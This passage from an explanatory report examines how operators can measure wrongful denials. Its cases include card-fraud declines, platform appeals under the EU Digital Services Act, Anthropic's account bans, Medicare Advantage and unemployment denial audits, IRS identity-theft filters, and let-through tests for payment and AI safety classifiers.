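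A shop has a better incentive, because fraud costs it money as well. If a shop makes $10 on a good $100 sale and loses $90 on a fraud, its best policy is to decline sales with more than a 10% probability of fraud. But if each good customer would have come back five times, and 32% of those it turns away never return, as Javelin's survey suggests, a false decline costs $26 on average and the best threshold is 22%. A shop that ignored the lost repeat sales would lose money by refusing every customer whose probability of fraud was between 10% and 22%.

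A shop needs to know how many good customers it is refusing. It can recognise returning customers by their accounts and addresses and see who stops coming after a decline. Some payment firms also let a few flagged payments through as a test. These efforts make most sense for large shops and processors, because small ones see too few declines to learn much, and for those whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

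The incentive to avoid wrongful denials is weaker for a bank, which loses little on each declined payment, and weaker still for a platform with billions of users who pay nothing. Hanson could not take her million followers to a competitor. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member McConnell argues that treating people fairly when closing their accounts is "good business". Meta had the same business reasons for years, but it did not publish a worldwide count of wrongful removals until December 2025, after politicians had long accused it of censorship. That count covers posts and other content, and the Oversight Board has asked platforms to report on account closures as well.

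## Telling people they were refused, and what appeals reveal

An operator can count its own mistakes, as Meta has begun to do, and it can also let the people it refuses report them. Many operators hear appeals and publish how many succeed. But a wrongful denial is counted in those figures only if the person learns of it, receives a reason she can dispute, has somewhere to appeal and does so. A reviewer then has to recognise the mistake, and the operator has to record it.

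### How the losses multiply

Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. The shares below are made up.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal | 80% | 800 |
| Receives a usable reason | 70% | 560 |
| Has a way to appeal | 80% | 448 |
| Appeals | 20% | 90 |
| Meets a reviewer who sees the mistake | 60% | 54 |
| Appears in the operator's records as an error | 90% | 48 |

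The operator counts only 48 of its 1,000 mistakes, even though all but one of the steps work more than half the time. To recover the true number, it would have to divide 48 by all six shares, and it usually knows almost none of them. Its count also rises when it treats people better. If clearer letters doubled the share who appeal, the operator would record twice as many errors without making any more.

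### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

Under Regulation B, an American lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must write to her and either give specific reasons or explain that she can ask for them within 60 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* does not allow the lender to tell her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

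A lender might mix up an applicant's file with that of someone with the same name who missed payments. She will probably accept a refusal letter that cites a low score, but if it cites unpaid debts, she will know something is wrong. When the refusal is based partly on a consumer report, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), so she knows where to look for the mix-up.

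The reasons can still lack detail. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires them to match the factors that the lender actually scored, but lets the lender write "length of residence" without telling an applicant that hers was too short. The regulation also gives her no right to have the decision reviewed. She can apply to another lender, but if that one accepts her, the first will probably never find out that it made a mistake.

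Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors (Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026)). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)). These requirements should help people whose data are wrong. They will do much less for people whose data are right but whose lender has set its threshold too strictly, because those people will find nothing to correct.

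None of this helps Anna, because Regulation B requires a notice only after an "adverse action", and CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* excludes a card refusal at the point of sale when the circumstances suggest fraud. There are good reasons for the exclusion, since a letter for every declined purchase would be expensive and might show thieves how they were detected. But it applies whenever the bank had grounds for suspicion, even if the suspicion was wrong, so an innocent shopper isn't entitled to a notice either.

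### Europe's wider duty

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a service to give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops a user's payments or suspends her account. This applies to any such restriction "regardless of why or how it was imposed" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Without the statement, an author whose post was demoted would see only that fewer people were reading it. Online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain to them free of charge (Prighter). After that, users can go to court or to an independent dispute body, which charges them little or nothing.

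The Act has an exception for spam, or "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A legitimate post that a filter mistakes for spam falls outside the exception, so its author is still entitled to a statement. But in practice the platform decides what is spam, and if its filter is wrong, the author may well hear nothing. Since spam makes up most of what Facebook removes, this could affect a lot of people.

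The Act also covers little of what AI companies do. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the Act applies to only some aspects of Claude.ai.

Where the duty applies, it has brought many mistakes to light. In two years, users complained to platforms about 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But very few of the people whose complaints failed went further. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, called such bodies the continent's best-kept secret, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

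### A hearing without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe is a useful test of the reviewer's step because it is independent of the platforms and publishes detailed results. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and made over 10,200 decisions. When it could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

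That 59% is not an overturn rate for wrongful denials, because most of the cases were about misses:

| What the user complained about | Cases in which the centre saw the content | Share in which it disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform left up a post that broke its rules | More than 2,100 | 63% |

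In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the centre never saw the content because the platform didn't send it within 30 days, so it found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as mistakes would put the platforms' error rate at 88%, so it matters whether a published rate includes them. Jahangir reports in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* that platforms lost over three-quarters of the 1,500 disputes in the centre's first report, but that figure also includes cases the centre didn't decide on their merits.

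Suspended users did worst. They sent more than 14,000 requests. Over 5,000 were within the centre's remit, but fewer than 150 got a decision from somebody who had seen the evidence. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, while YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The centre also doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it couldn't have helped many of the people in the previous section whom Meta banned over suspected child exploitation.

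User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had similar difficulties. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but only 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's success.

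Winning an appeal doesn't always help the user either, because platforms don't have to follow the decision. The final outcome matched what User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The bottom row shows the latest figures, published in July (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

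| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, 42,000 bans were known to be wrongful, or 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans, though neither figure is the true count.

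The estimate of 1.2 million is probably much too high, because it assumes that bans nobody appealed were as likely to be wrong as bans that were appealed. Someone who uses software to open thousands of accounts has no reason to appeal each ban when he can open more accounts. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its bans hit accounts like these, but with 11.4 million bans in six months, it could easily be most of them.

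The 42,000 is probably too low. Some wronged users give up, especially if they weren't paying for the account, and some assume they must have broken a rule. Reviewers also uphold some wrongful bans, as a moderator at Instagram apparently did with the London teacher's. Anthropic may also have restored a few accounts that did break the rules, which would raise the count slightly.

The total depends on how many wronged users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed:

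| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Total wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 336,000 |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million |

As the last row shows, the high estimate assumes that people with a genuine grievance appeal no more often than everyone else, including spammers, which is hard to believe. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing the same figures for paying customers alone, since few people pay for accounts they expect to lose.

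The change over time is more informative than any single row. Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous. It may also have begun banning more ordinary customers, who have more to lose and can make a better case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so at least some rule-breakers were paying customers.

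The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. Anthropic's report on the second half of 2024 mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, which governs what people may do with Claude (Anthropic, 2025), and the company gave the same ground in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use its products (Anthropic, 2026). A rule about location is easy to apply wrongly, as HMRC found with its travel records. But the wider grounds can't be the whole explanation, because they already appeared in the report on late 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by ground.

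The July figures drew wide attention only in October, after a wave of bans angered developers in China. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, called the figures outrageous and treated the low success rate as proof that appealing was nearly pointless. That could be right, but one would expect the same rate if nearly nine in ten of the appealed bans were justified.

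### Few appeals, mostly successful

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, appeals are also rare, but most succeed. In 2024, insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for prior approval and refused 4.1 million at least in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, roughly 470,000, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026)). About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

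In the newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2025, down from 80.7% earlier. The fall may not be real, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers and is an average weighted by membership. Insurers also don't have to publish more than percentages, so a company that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none, and nobody can calculate what share of the 2025 refusals led to an appeal.

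A high success rate on appeal may reflect missing paperwork rather than bad judgement. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer refuses, and the doctor appeals with the scan enclosed. The patient qualified all along, so the refusal was wrong for her, but the reviewer judged the original file correctly. An insurer with many cases like this needs a better form more than a looser threshold. The published figures don't separate missing paperwork from bad judgement.

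The success rate of appeals also depends on whether anyone outside the insurer checks its decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, has no such automatic check on its private insurers, and only 47% of appeals to them succeeded in 2025. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers consider first appeals more carefully because they expect outside review. If so, part of the gap between Medicare Advantage's 67% and Medicaid's 47% reflects more careful review of appeals rather than worse refusals.

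### What an overturn rate can show

Appeal figures can give a range, like Manski's, for the share of denials that were wrong. The lowest possible share comes from counting every unappealed refusal as right, and the highest from counting them all as wrong. Both depend on reviewers having decided the appeals correctly.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
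|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans, first half of 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% to 97% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so these figures alone can't show which of the three systems was the most accurate. The low ends are still useful. Medicare Advantage insurers refused roughly 380,000 requests in 2024 that they later approved, too many for them to dismiss as anecdotes.

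Comparing operators by their overturn rates can mislead, because the rate depends on how hard it is to appeal. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly. One requires a long form and a doctor's letter, so only 50 patients appeal, 45 of them with good cases, and its overturn rate is 90%. The other lets patients appeal with one click, and 500 do, 250 of them with good cases, so its overturn rate is 50%. The second insurer looks more accurate, but it made as many mistakes as the first and corrected more than five times as many of them.

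Bulk filing can also distort the figures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the year before, and blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing its complaint portal (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). A surge of weak appeals will lower an operator's overturn rate even if its screen hasn't changed.

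The rate is most useful within a single system whose appeals process stays the same. A sudden jump like Anthropic's is a good reason to review the recent bans. Differences between rules can also show where to look first. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, compared with 48% of removals for nudity.

To measure the share of denials that are wrong, an operator has to include people who never appealed. Someone has to draw a random sample of all denials and read the files, as the health department's inspector general has done for Medicare Advantage.

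## Checking a random sample of denials

A denial audit is a fresh review of a random sample of denied cases. Medicare Advantage insurers had been reversing about 75% of the denials that people appealed. But the health department's audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022), estimated that only 13% of denials of prior approval requests were wrong. The patients who appealed evidently had much stronger cases than those who didn't.

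### Running an audit

The auditor must first define a wrongful denial, because the definition can change the result greatly. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that California's unemployment agency made some error in 97% of the denials it issued to people for earning too little, but only 26% of these denials were wrong in their result. In most of the others, the agency had skipped a required step, but the person had not earned enough to qualify. Both figures are useful, but only the 26% is a wrong-denial share.

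Next the auditor needs a list of every denial, because a case missing from the list can't be sampled. The list has to include denials that don't look like denials, such as payments that timed out, questions that went to a weaker AI model and claims an agency closed because a document never arrived. The federal audit of unemployment claims covers only formal, documented denials, so it leaves out anyone who gave up halfway through the application. The U.S. Department of Labor checks each state's list against other counts of the state's denials and attaches a warning to the results if they differ too much.

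A computer should then pick the cases at random. Officials who choose the cases themselves may avoid embarrassing ones, and those who look for the worst cases will overestimate the error rate. Social Security's targeted denial reviews correct more mistakes per file than a random sample would, but they can't show how often denials are wrong overall.

Reviewers should look for new evidence, because a reviewer who only rereads the file that led to a refusal will usually find that the two match. A bank can find out whether it wrongly declined Anna's payment by asking her. An AI company can have a biologist read a sample of blocked biology questions, though the biologist may not be able to tell who was asking.

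Finally, the auditor estimates the share of denials that were wrong and publishes it with the definition of a wrongful denial, the margin of error and the number of cases that nobody could settle. Suppose reviewers read 384 denials and find 38 wrong and 40 impossible to judge. The share of wrongful denials in the sample is then between about 10% and 20%, so reporting only the 10% would be misleading.

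### How many cases to read

To estimate a share *s* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *e*²

cases. For a share near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384. The total number of denials does not appear in the formula, so 384 cases work as well for 11 million banned accounts as for 10,000 refused benefit claims. At half an hour per case, one person could read them in about five weeks. Precision gets expensive after that, because a margin of one point takes about 3,460 cases.

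If the reviewers find no errors, they can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of denials were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an auditor who finds no mistakes in 300 cases can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. That may still be a lot of people, since 1% of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would be 114,000.

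The result also gives the false positive rate, if the operator has a rough idea of its misses. If *W* is the estimated number of wrongful denials, *A* the number of approvals and *M* the number of misses among them, the rate is *W* / (*W* + *A* − *M*). For example, suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims and refuses 10,000, and an audit finds that 10% of the refusals, or 1,000, were wrong. If 5,000 of the 190,000 approved claims were ineligible, the false positive rate is 1,000 out of 186,000, or 0.54%. With 10,000 misses, it would only rise to 0.55%. The audit's 3-point margin of error matters more, since it means the rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 0.7%.

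### Reading more cases near the threshold

The agency in this example may care most about the claims that only just crossed its threshold, because those are the ones it would approve if it loosened the threshold a little. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 refusals fall in this group. A simple random sample of 380 would include only about 76 of them. The auditor can deliberately read more:

| Refused claims | Number | Read | Found wrong | Estimated wrongful refusals |
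|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the threshold | 2,000 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 800 |
| Well past the threshold | 8,000 | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 380 | 122 | 1,000 |

The auditor has to scale up each group separately before adding them. Dividing 122 by 380 would give a wrongful refusal rate of 32%, when the right estimate is 10%. The overall estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample, but the margin of error for the group near the threshold shrinks from 11 points to 5.5.

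The agency can then see what a looser threshold would do. Approving the whole group near the threshold would prevent 800 wrongful denials and let through 1,200 ineligible claims, so it is worth doing if a wrongful denial is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

### Medicare Advantage

The inspector general's office asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage patients, for a list of every denial they issued in the first week of June 2019. From nearly 283,000 denials, it drew 250 refusals of prior approval and 250 refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received. It dropped 70 cases that didn't fit the study, such as requests for extra benefits that traditional Medicare doesn't cover.

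Experts in medical billing checked the other 430 against Medicare's rules. In 162 cases the answer depended on whether the patient needed the treatment, so a doctor also read the records. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three doctors had to agree on an answer.

Reviewers judged that 13% of the refused requests for prior approval and 18% of the refused bills met the rules. Across the 15 insurers, that comes to about 1,600 patients and 29,000 bills in one week. The inspector general's office calculated that, at that rate, the insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests for prior approval over the year.

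Reading the files also showed how the mistakes happened. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had paid for a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such rule, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer said it lacked records of a patient's earlier treatment, but they were already in the file. A count of successful appeals would have recorded these cases only as two reversals, without the reasons, and only if the patients had appealed.

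### Unemployment claims

The largest regular denial audit is probably the one on American unemployment insurance. States must take part. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, every state draws a random sample of its denials each week, at least 150 a year for each of three kinds of denial. Investigators go through the agency's records and try to contact the claimant, the employer and anybody else who might know the facts. For the year to June 2023 they found:

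| Reason for the denial | Denials | Wrong | Wrong and still uncorrected when the audit finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned too little | 1.43 million | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Later conditions, such as looking for work | 3.30 million | 12.9% | 10.8% |

These total about 743,000 wrongful denials in a year. Agencies and appeal hearings had corrected only about one in six of them by the time the investigators finished. Some of the rest may have been overturned later, but a count of successful appeals at that point would have missed most of the errors.

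The number of people who lost money is somewhat lower, because investigators check only the reason the agency gave. If an agency wrongly decides that a man resigned, the denial counts as wrong even if he would have got nothing anyway because he wasn't looking for work. This was true of about a quarter of the errors Massachusetts made in denials over how a job ended.

Error rates vary widely by state. Among denials over later conditions, 36% were wrong in California and 2% in Arkansas. The California sample had 128 cases, which gives a margin of error of 9 points. This is too few cases to show whether the state improves from one year to the next, but easily enough to show that its error rate is much higher than Arkansas's.

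The audit can also show why denials were wrong. Georgia wrongly refused 35% of the people it turned down for low earnings. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials, and a separate audit of paid claims found that Georgia had the right wages only half the time. A looser earnings rule would do little to correct those records. O'Rourke found that the agency's normal procedures could not have detected 73% of the mistakes, which were discovered because an investigator asked someone.

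### Tax refunds

The IRS, the American tax authority, tries to settle every case its identity-theft filters flag, so it can measure how often they are wrong without taking a sample. Its 76 filters look for returns that a thief may have filed in someone else's name. If the IRS can't clear a return from its own data, it writes to the taxpayer and holds the refund until they prove their identity. According to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, 52% of the returns the filters selected in 2024 were legitimate, compared with 55% in 2023 and an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022.

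In 2024 the filters held up 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4% of all returns filed. An official defending the filters can cite the 1.4%, while a critic can cite the 52%.

The 52% may also be too low. By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns its filters had flagged that year. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, which left about 1.8 million unresolved. Many of these probably came from thieves who couldn't answer the letter, but others may have come from real taxpayers who had moved or couldn't complete the identity check. If all 1.8 million were legitimate, the wrong-denial share would be 96%. Tracking down the people named on a few hundred randomly chosen unresolved returns could narrow that range.

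An average error rate can understate the errors that a filter change adds. In 2024 the IRS stopped exempting one group of returns from some of its filters (the group's identity is redacted in the published audit). Selections from that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. Of the 185,000 additional returns selected, about 114,000 (62%) were legitimate.

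The IRS argues that proving your identity is a much smaller nuisance than having a thief file in your name, which takes its staff about 18 months to sort out. Returns go through an average of 13 days after taxpayers prove their identity, but TIGTA didn't check how long it takes people to prove it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS office that helps taxpayers, counted almost 3.4 million returns still on hold in mid-April 2025 for possible identity theft and other reasons (*Review of the 2025 Filing Season*, 2025). A year later, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) again listed returns on hold for review among the causes of late refunds.

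### When the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer who knows that a computer flagged a case will tend to agree with the flag. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that examiners predictably over-rely on an AI's risk score when they work under pressure, and that agencies should audit how people use these tools as well as how accurate the tools are. The same tendency can bias a denial audit. The simplest protection is to hide the score and the original decision from reviewers, and to mix in some approved cases so they can't assume every file is a denial.

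The audits described here don't seem to have done this. In the Medicare Advantage study, the billing experts started from the rules the insurer had cited for its refusal. The panel of three doctors met mainly when the first doctor disagreed with the insurer. If the first doctor wrongly sided with the insurer and had no doubts, nobody checked that decision, so the 13% is more likely to be too low than too high.

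Mistakes in the other direction matter more when wrongful denials are rare. Let *a* be the share of wrongful denials that reviewers uphold, and *b* the share of correct denials that they mistakenly call wrong. The audit will then report

*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × *b*

instead of the true share *s*. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 5%, a true share of 10% shows up as 11.5%, which is close enough. A true share of 1% shows up as 5.7%, and most of the "wrongful denials" in that audit would be the reviewers' own mistakes. An operator that believes its screen is nearly always right should have two people read each case separately, and a third settle the disagreements.

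Reviewers may also lack the evidence that would show a denial was wrong. Unemployment investigators never heard from the claimant in 43% to 57% of the denials they studied, depending on the type of denial, since many people had moved or gone back to work. The U.S. Department of Labor says investigators can usually learn enough from employers and records, but the claimant might dispute the employer's account of why they left the job. When the same investigators check claims that the state paid, they find errors in 25% of cases where the claimant didn't answer and 14% where the claimant did, partly because claimants have to show they are eligible. If not answering hurts people whose claims were paid, it probably also leaves many wrongful denials undetected. The Medicare Advantage reviewers had a similar problem, because they saw only the records that the insurers sent them.

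Some cases have no agreed right answer. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for CT scans says no such test has to come first, and the doctors thought the scan necessary. But officials at the Medicare agency, CMS, told the inspector general's office that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and didn't "contradict" Medicare's. The office couldn't determine whether CMS would have called this refusal a mistake. It counted the case by Medicare's coverage rules and explained the dispute, so readers who prefer the insurers' interpretation can discount the 13%.

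Reviewers may work for the body they are checking, as do the state employees who audit their own state's unemployment denials. Federal rules limit how much they can flatter the figures, since the Department of Labor supplies the software that draws the sample and publishes a note when a state skips weeks. California's staff reported that their own agency was wrong 36% of the time, so not all of them are hiding errors. A greater danger is that reviewers share their employer's view of the law. If the Australian benefits agency had audited Robodebt with reviewers who accepted its averaging of annual income, they would have approved nearly every unlawful debt.

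### What the audits changed

The Medicare Advantage audit led to changes, perhaps because it described practices specific enough to forbid. The inspector general's office asked CMS for clearer guidance on insurers' use of their own criteria, better audits and action on processing errors, and CMS agreed to all three. A federal rule that took effect in 2024 lets insurers use their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. Some insurers reversed denials as soon as the auditors asked for the files. One insurer found that the programming error that left a $108 bill unpaid might have affected 163 other claims.

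But nobody seems to have repeated the study across the programme, so the 13% still comes from one week in 2019. CMS inspects a sample of denials at some insurers every year but doesn't calculate a rate from it. Since 2026 insurers have had to publish how often they refuse requests. Healthcare Dive reports that they refused at least one standard request in eight, but that figure can't show whether the refusals were right.

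The unemployment audit has much better data but has apparently led to less change. In most years since 2011, 10% to 15% of each kind of denial has been wrong. The investigators' findings help the people in the sample when the law still allows a correction, but that is perhaps 2,700 people out of 743,000, and some of them still get nothing. Georgia couldn't pay more than a quarter of those it had wrongly refused for low earnings, probably because its deadlines for changing a decision had passed. Other people had understandably stopped filing the weekly claims they needed for back pay after being refused.

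As in SNAP, wrongful denials don't count toward the headline error rate, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* defines as overpayments plus underpayments. That rate was 14.9% of benefits in the year to June 2023. The department doesn't put a dollar value on wrongful denials, but a pilot study in the late 1990s estimated that they cost workers over 3% of what states paid in regular benefits. If that share still held, workers would have lost about $800 million in 2023, more than five times the underpayments included in the official rate.

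Another flaw in SNAP's separate audit of refused and closed cases is that its case and procedural error rate counts a wrongly refused family the same as an ineligible one that got a defective letter. Iowa's 45.70% therefore doesn't show how many eligible families the state turned away. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists this rate, payment accuracy, and speed as the three things on which the USDA evaluates a state, but the new charges depend only on payment errors. When the USDA announced the payment error rates in June 2026, it promised that state waste would come "with consequences".

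At the IRS, the staff who design the filters receive the figures and can act on them. They have reduced the legitimate share of selected returns, and from 2023 to 2025 they released almost 634,000 returns that a second analysis rated unlikely to be theft. Yet the 2026 audit's only recommendation was to ask for a law making pension payers and casinos report earlier, so that the IRS could catch more fraud. Earlier reports might also help clear honest taxpayers, but the auditors presented the change as a way to protect revenue, and the IRS estimated its value at $944 million over ten years. The auditors did not estimate how many legitimate refunds it would release.

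## Testing with let-through cases and known-good cases

A reviewer who reads the file on a declined payment still has to guess how the payment would have turned out. The operator can find out by letting a small random share of flagged cases proceed, which is called a let-through test. Where a single bad case could do too much harm, the operator can instead submit requests it knows are harmless and count how many the screen blocks.

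### Letting some payments through

Stripe's engineers have run tests like this on card payments. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 conference talk by Manapat, describes a system that randomly lets through about one in 20 of the payments it would otherwise block. It logs each payment's score, its chance of being let through, and the decision. The engineers then have to wait for the result, because a cardholder may take two months to notice a fraud and dispute it.

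Suppose a payment firm marks 10,000 payments a month for blocking and lets 500 of them through at random. If 300 prove good and 200 fraudulent, about 60% of the marked payments are good, or 6,000 a month, give or take 430. Each let-through payment has a weight of 20, because it had one chance in 20 of getting through and so represents 20 marked payments. The same weights can be used to estimate the share of fraud the screen catches. The 200 frauds represent 4,000, so if another 1,000 frauds scored below the threshold for blocking, the screen catches about 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%.

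If each of the 200 frauds costs the firm $90 in lost goods and each of the 300 good sales earns $10, a month's test costs $18,000 − $3,000 = $15,000.

There is a cheaper way to do it. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. For the same 10,000 payments, that could look like this:

| Score | Marked for blocking | Chance of getting through | Let through | Proved good | Weight | Estimated good payments |
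|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–79 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 370 | 10 | 3,700 |
| 80–89 | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 84 | 25 | 2,100 |
| 90–99 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 550 | 456 | | 6,000 |

Only 94 frauds get through, the cost falls to about $3,900, and the estimate of 6,000 is slightly more precise than before. The firm also learns that only 7.5% of the payments scoring 75 to 79 were fraudulent. A shop with these costs should block a payment only if the chance of fraud is above 10%, so it would gain about $10,000 a month by accepting the whole group. The 7.5% could be off by 2.6 points either way, so a careful shop might run the test for another month first. About 70% of the payments scoring 80 to 89, like Anna's, were good, but the shop still makes more money by blocking them all.

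The firm can use this log to grade any new model or threshold without putting it into service. It can also use the weights when it retrains, so that the new model learns from the kinds of payment the old one blocked.

Manapat reports that Stripe's first charts of its accuracy fluctuated sharply. A payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries a weight of 10,000, so one such payment entering or leaving the 90-day window moved the whole line. Manapat also notes that a thief whose card is declined will often try again. The random draw therefore has to cover the whole checkout session, or the results will count one thief many times.

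Another problem is that when a processor lets a suspect payment through and it turns out to be fraud, the shop bears the loss. In a fair test, the processor would refund the shop, which a large processor could easily afford.

With data like these, a firm can publish a false positive rate. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, that makes about 1,000 wrongful blocks and 1,000 frauds. So even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

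### When one bad case is too many

A let-through test is easy to justify when the harm it risks is the loss of a modest sum of money. Benefit agencies could run one cheaply, and HMRC now does something similar by continuing to pay flagged families for a month while it asks them for proof.

Requests that might help somebody build a weapon are at the other extreme. On the rough figures used earlier to set a threshold for biological attacks, each dangerous request let through costs $1 million. If one blocked biology request in 500 came from somebody dangerous, letting 500 through would do $1 million of expected harm. The company would also learn very little, because it seldom finds out what users do with its answers.

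An AI company can still audit a random sample of blocked requests. Its reviewers could also read the answers the model would have given, since the system can generate an answer without sending it.

An operator can also run a looser classifier beside the live one, recording its decisions without acting on them. Suppose the live classifier blocks 10,000 requests a week and the looser one would have blocked only 3,000 of them. Reviewers then read a random sample of 400 from the 7,000 requests that the looser one would have released. If they judge four of them dangerous, switching classifiers would let through about 70 dangerous requests a week and free about 6,930 harmless ones. The switch is worth making if letting through a dangerous request is less than 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Because the estimate of 70 rests on only four cases, the true number could be anywhere from about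 20 to 180. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 3,000 requests that both classifiers would block are harmless.

A stricter screen is much easier to test this way, because every case it would have blocked goes ahead as usual while it runs silently. In payments, the outcomes then come in through disputes, so a shop considering a tighter threshold can find out for free how many good customers it would turn away, unless an attack is too urgent to wait for the disputes.

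### Questions known to be harmless

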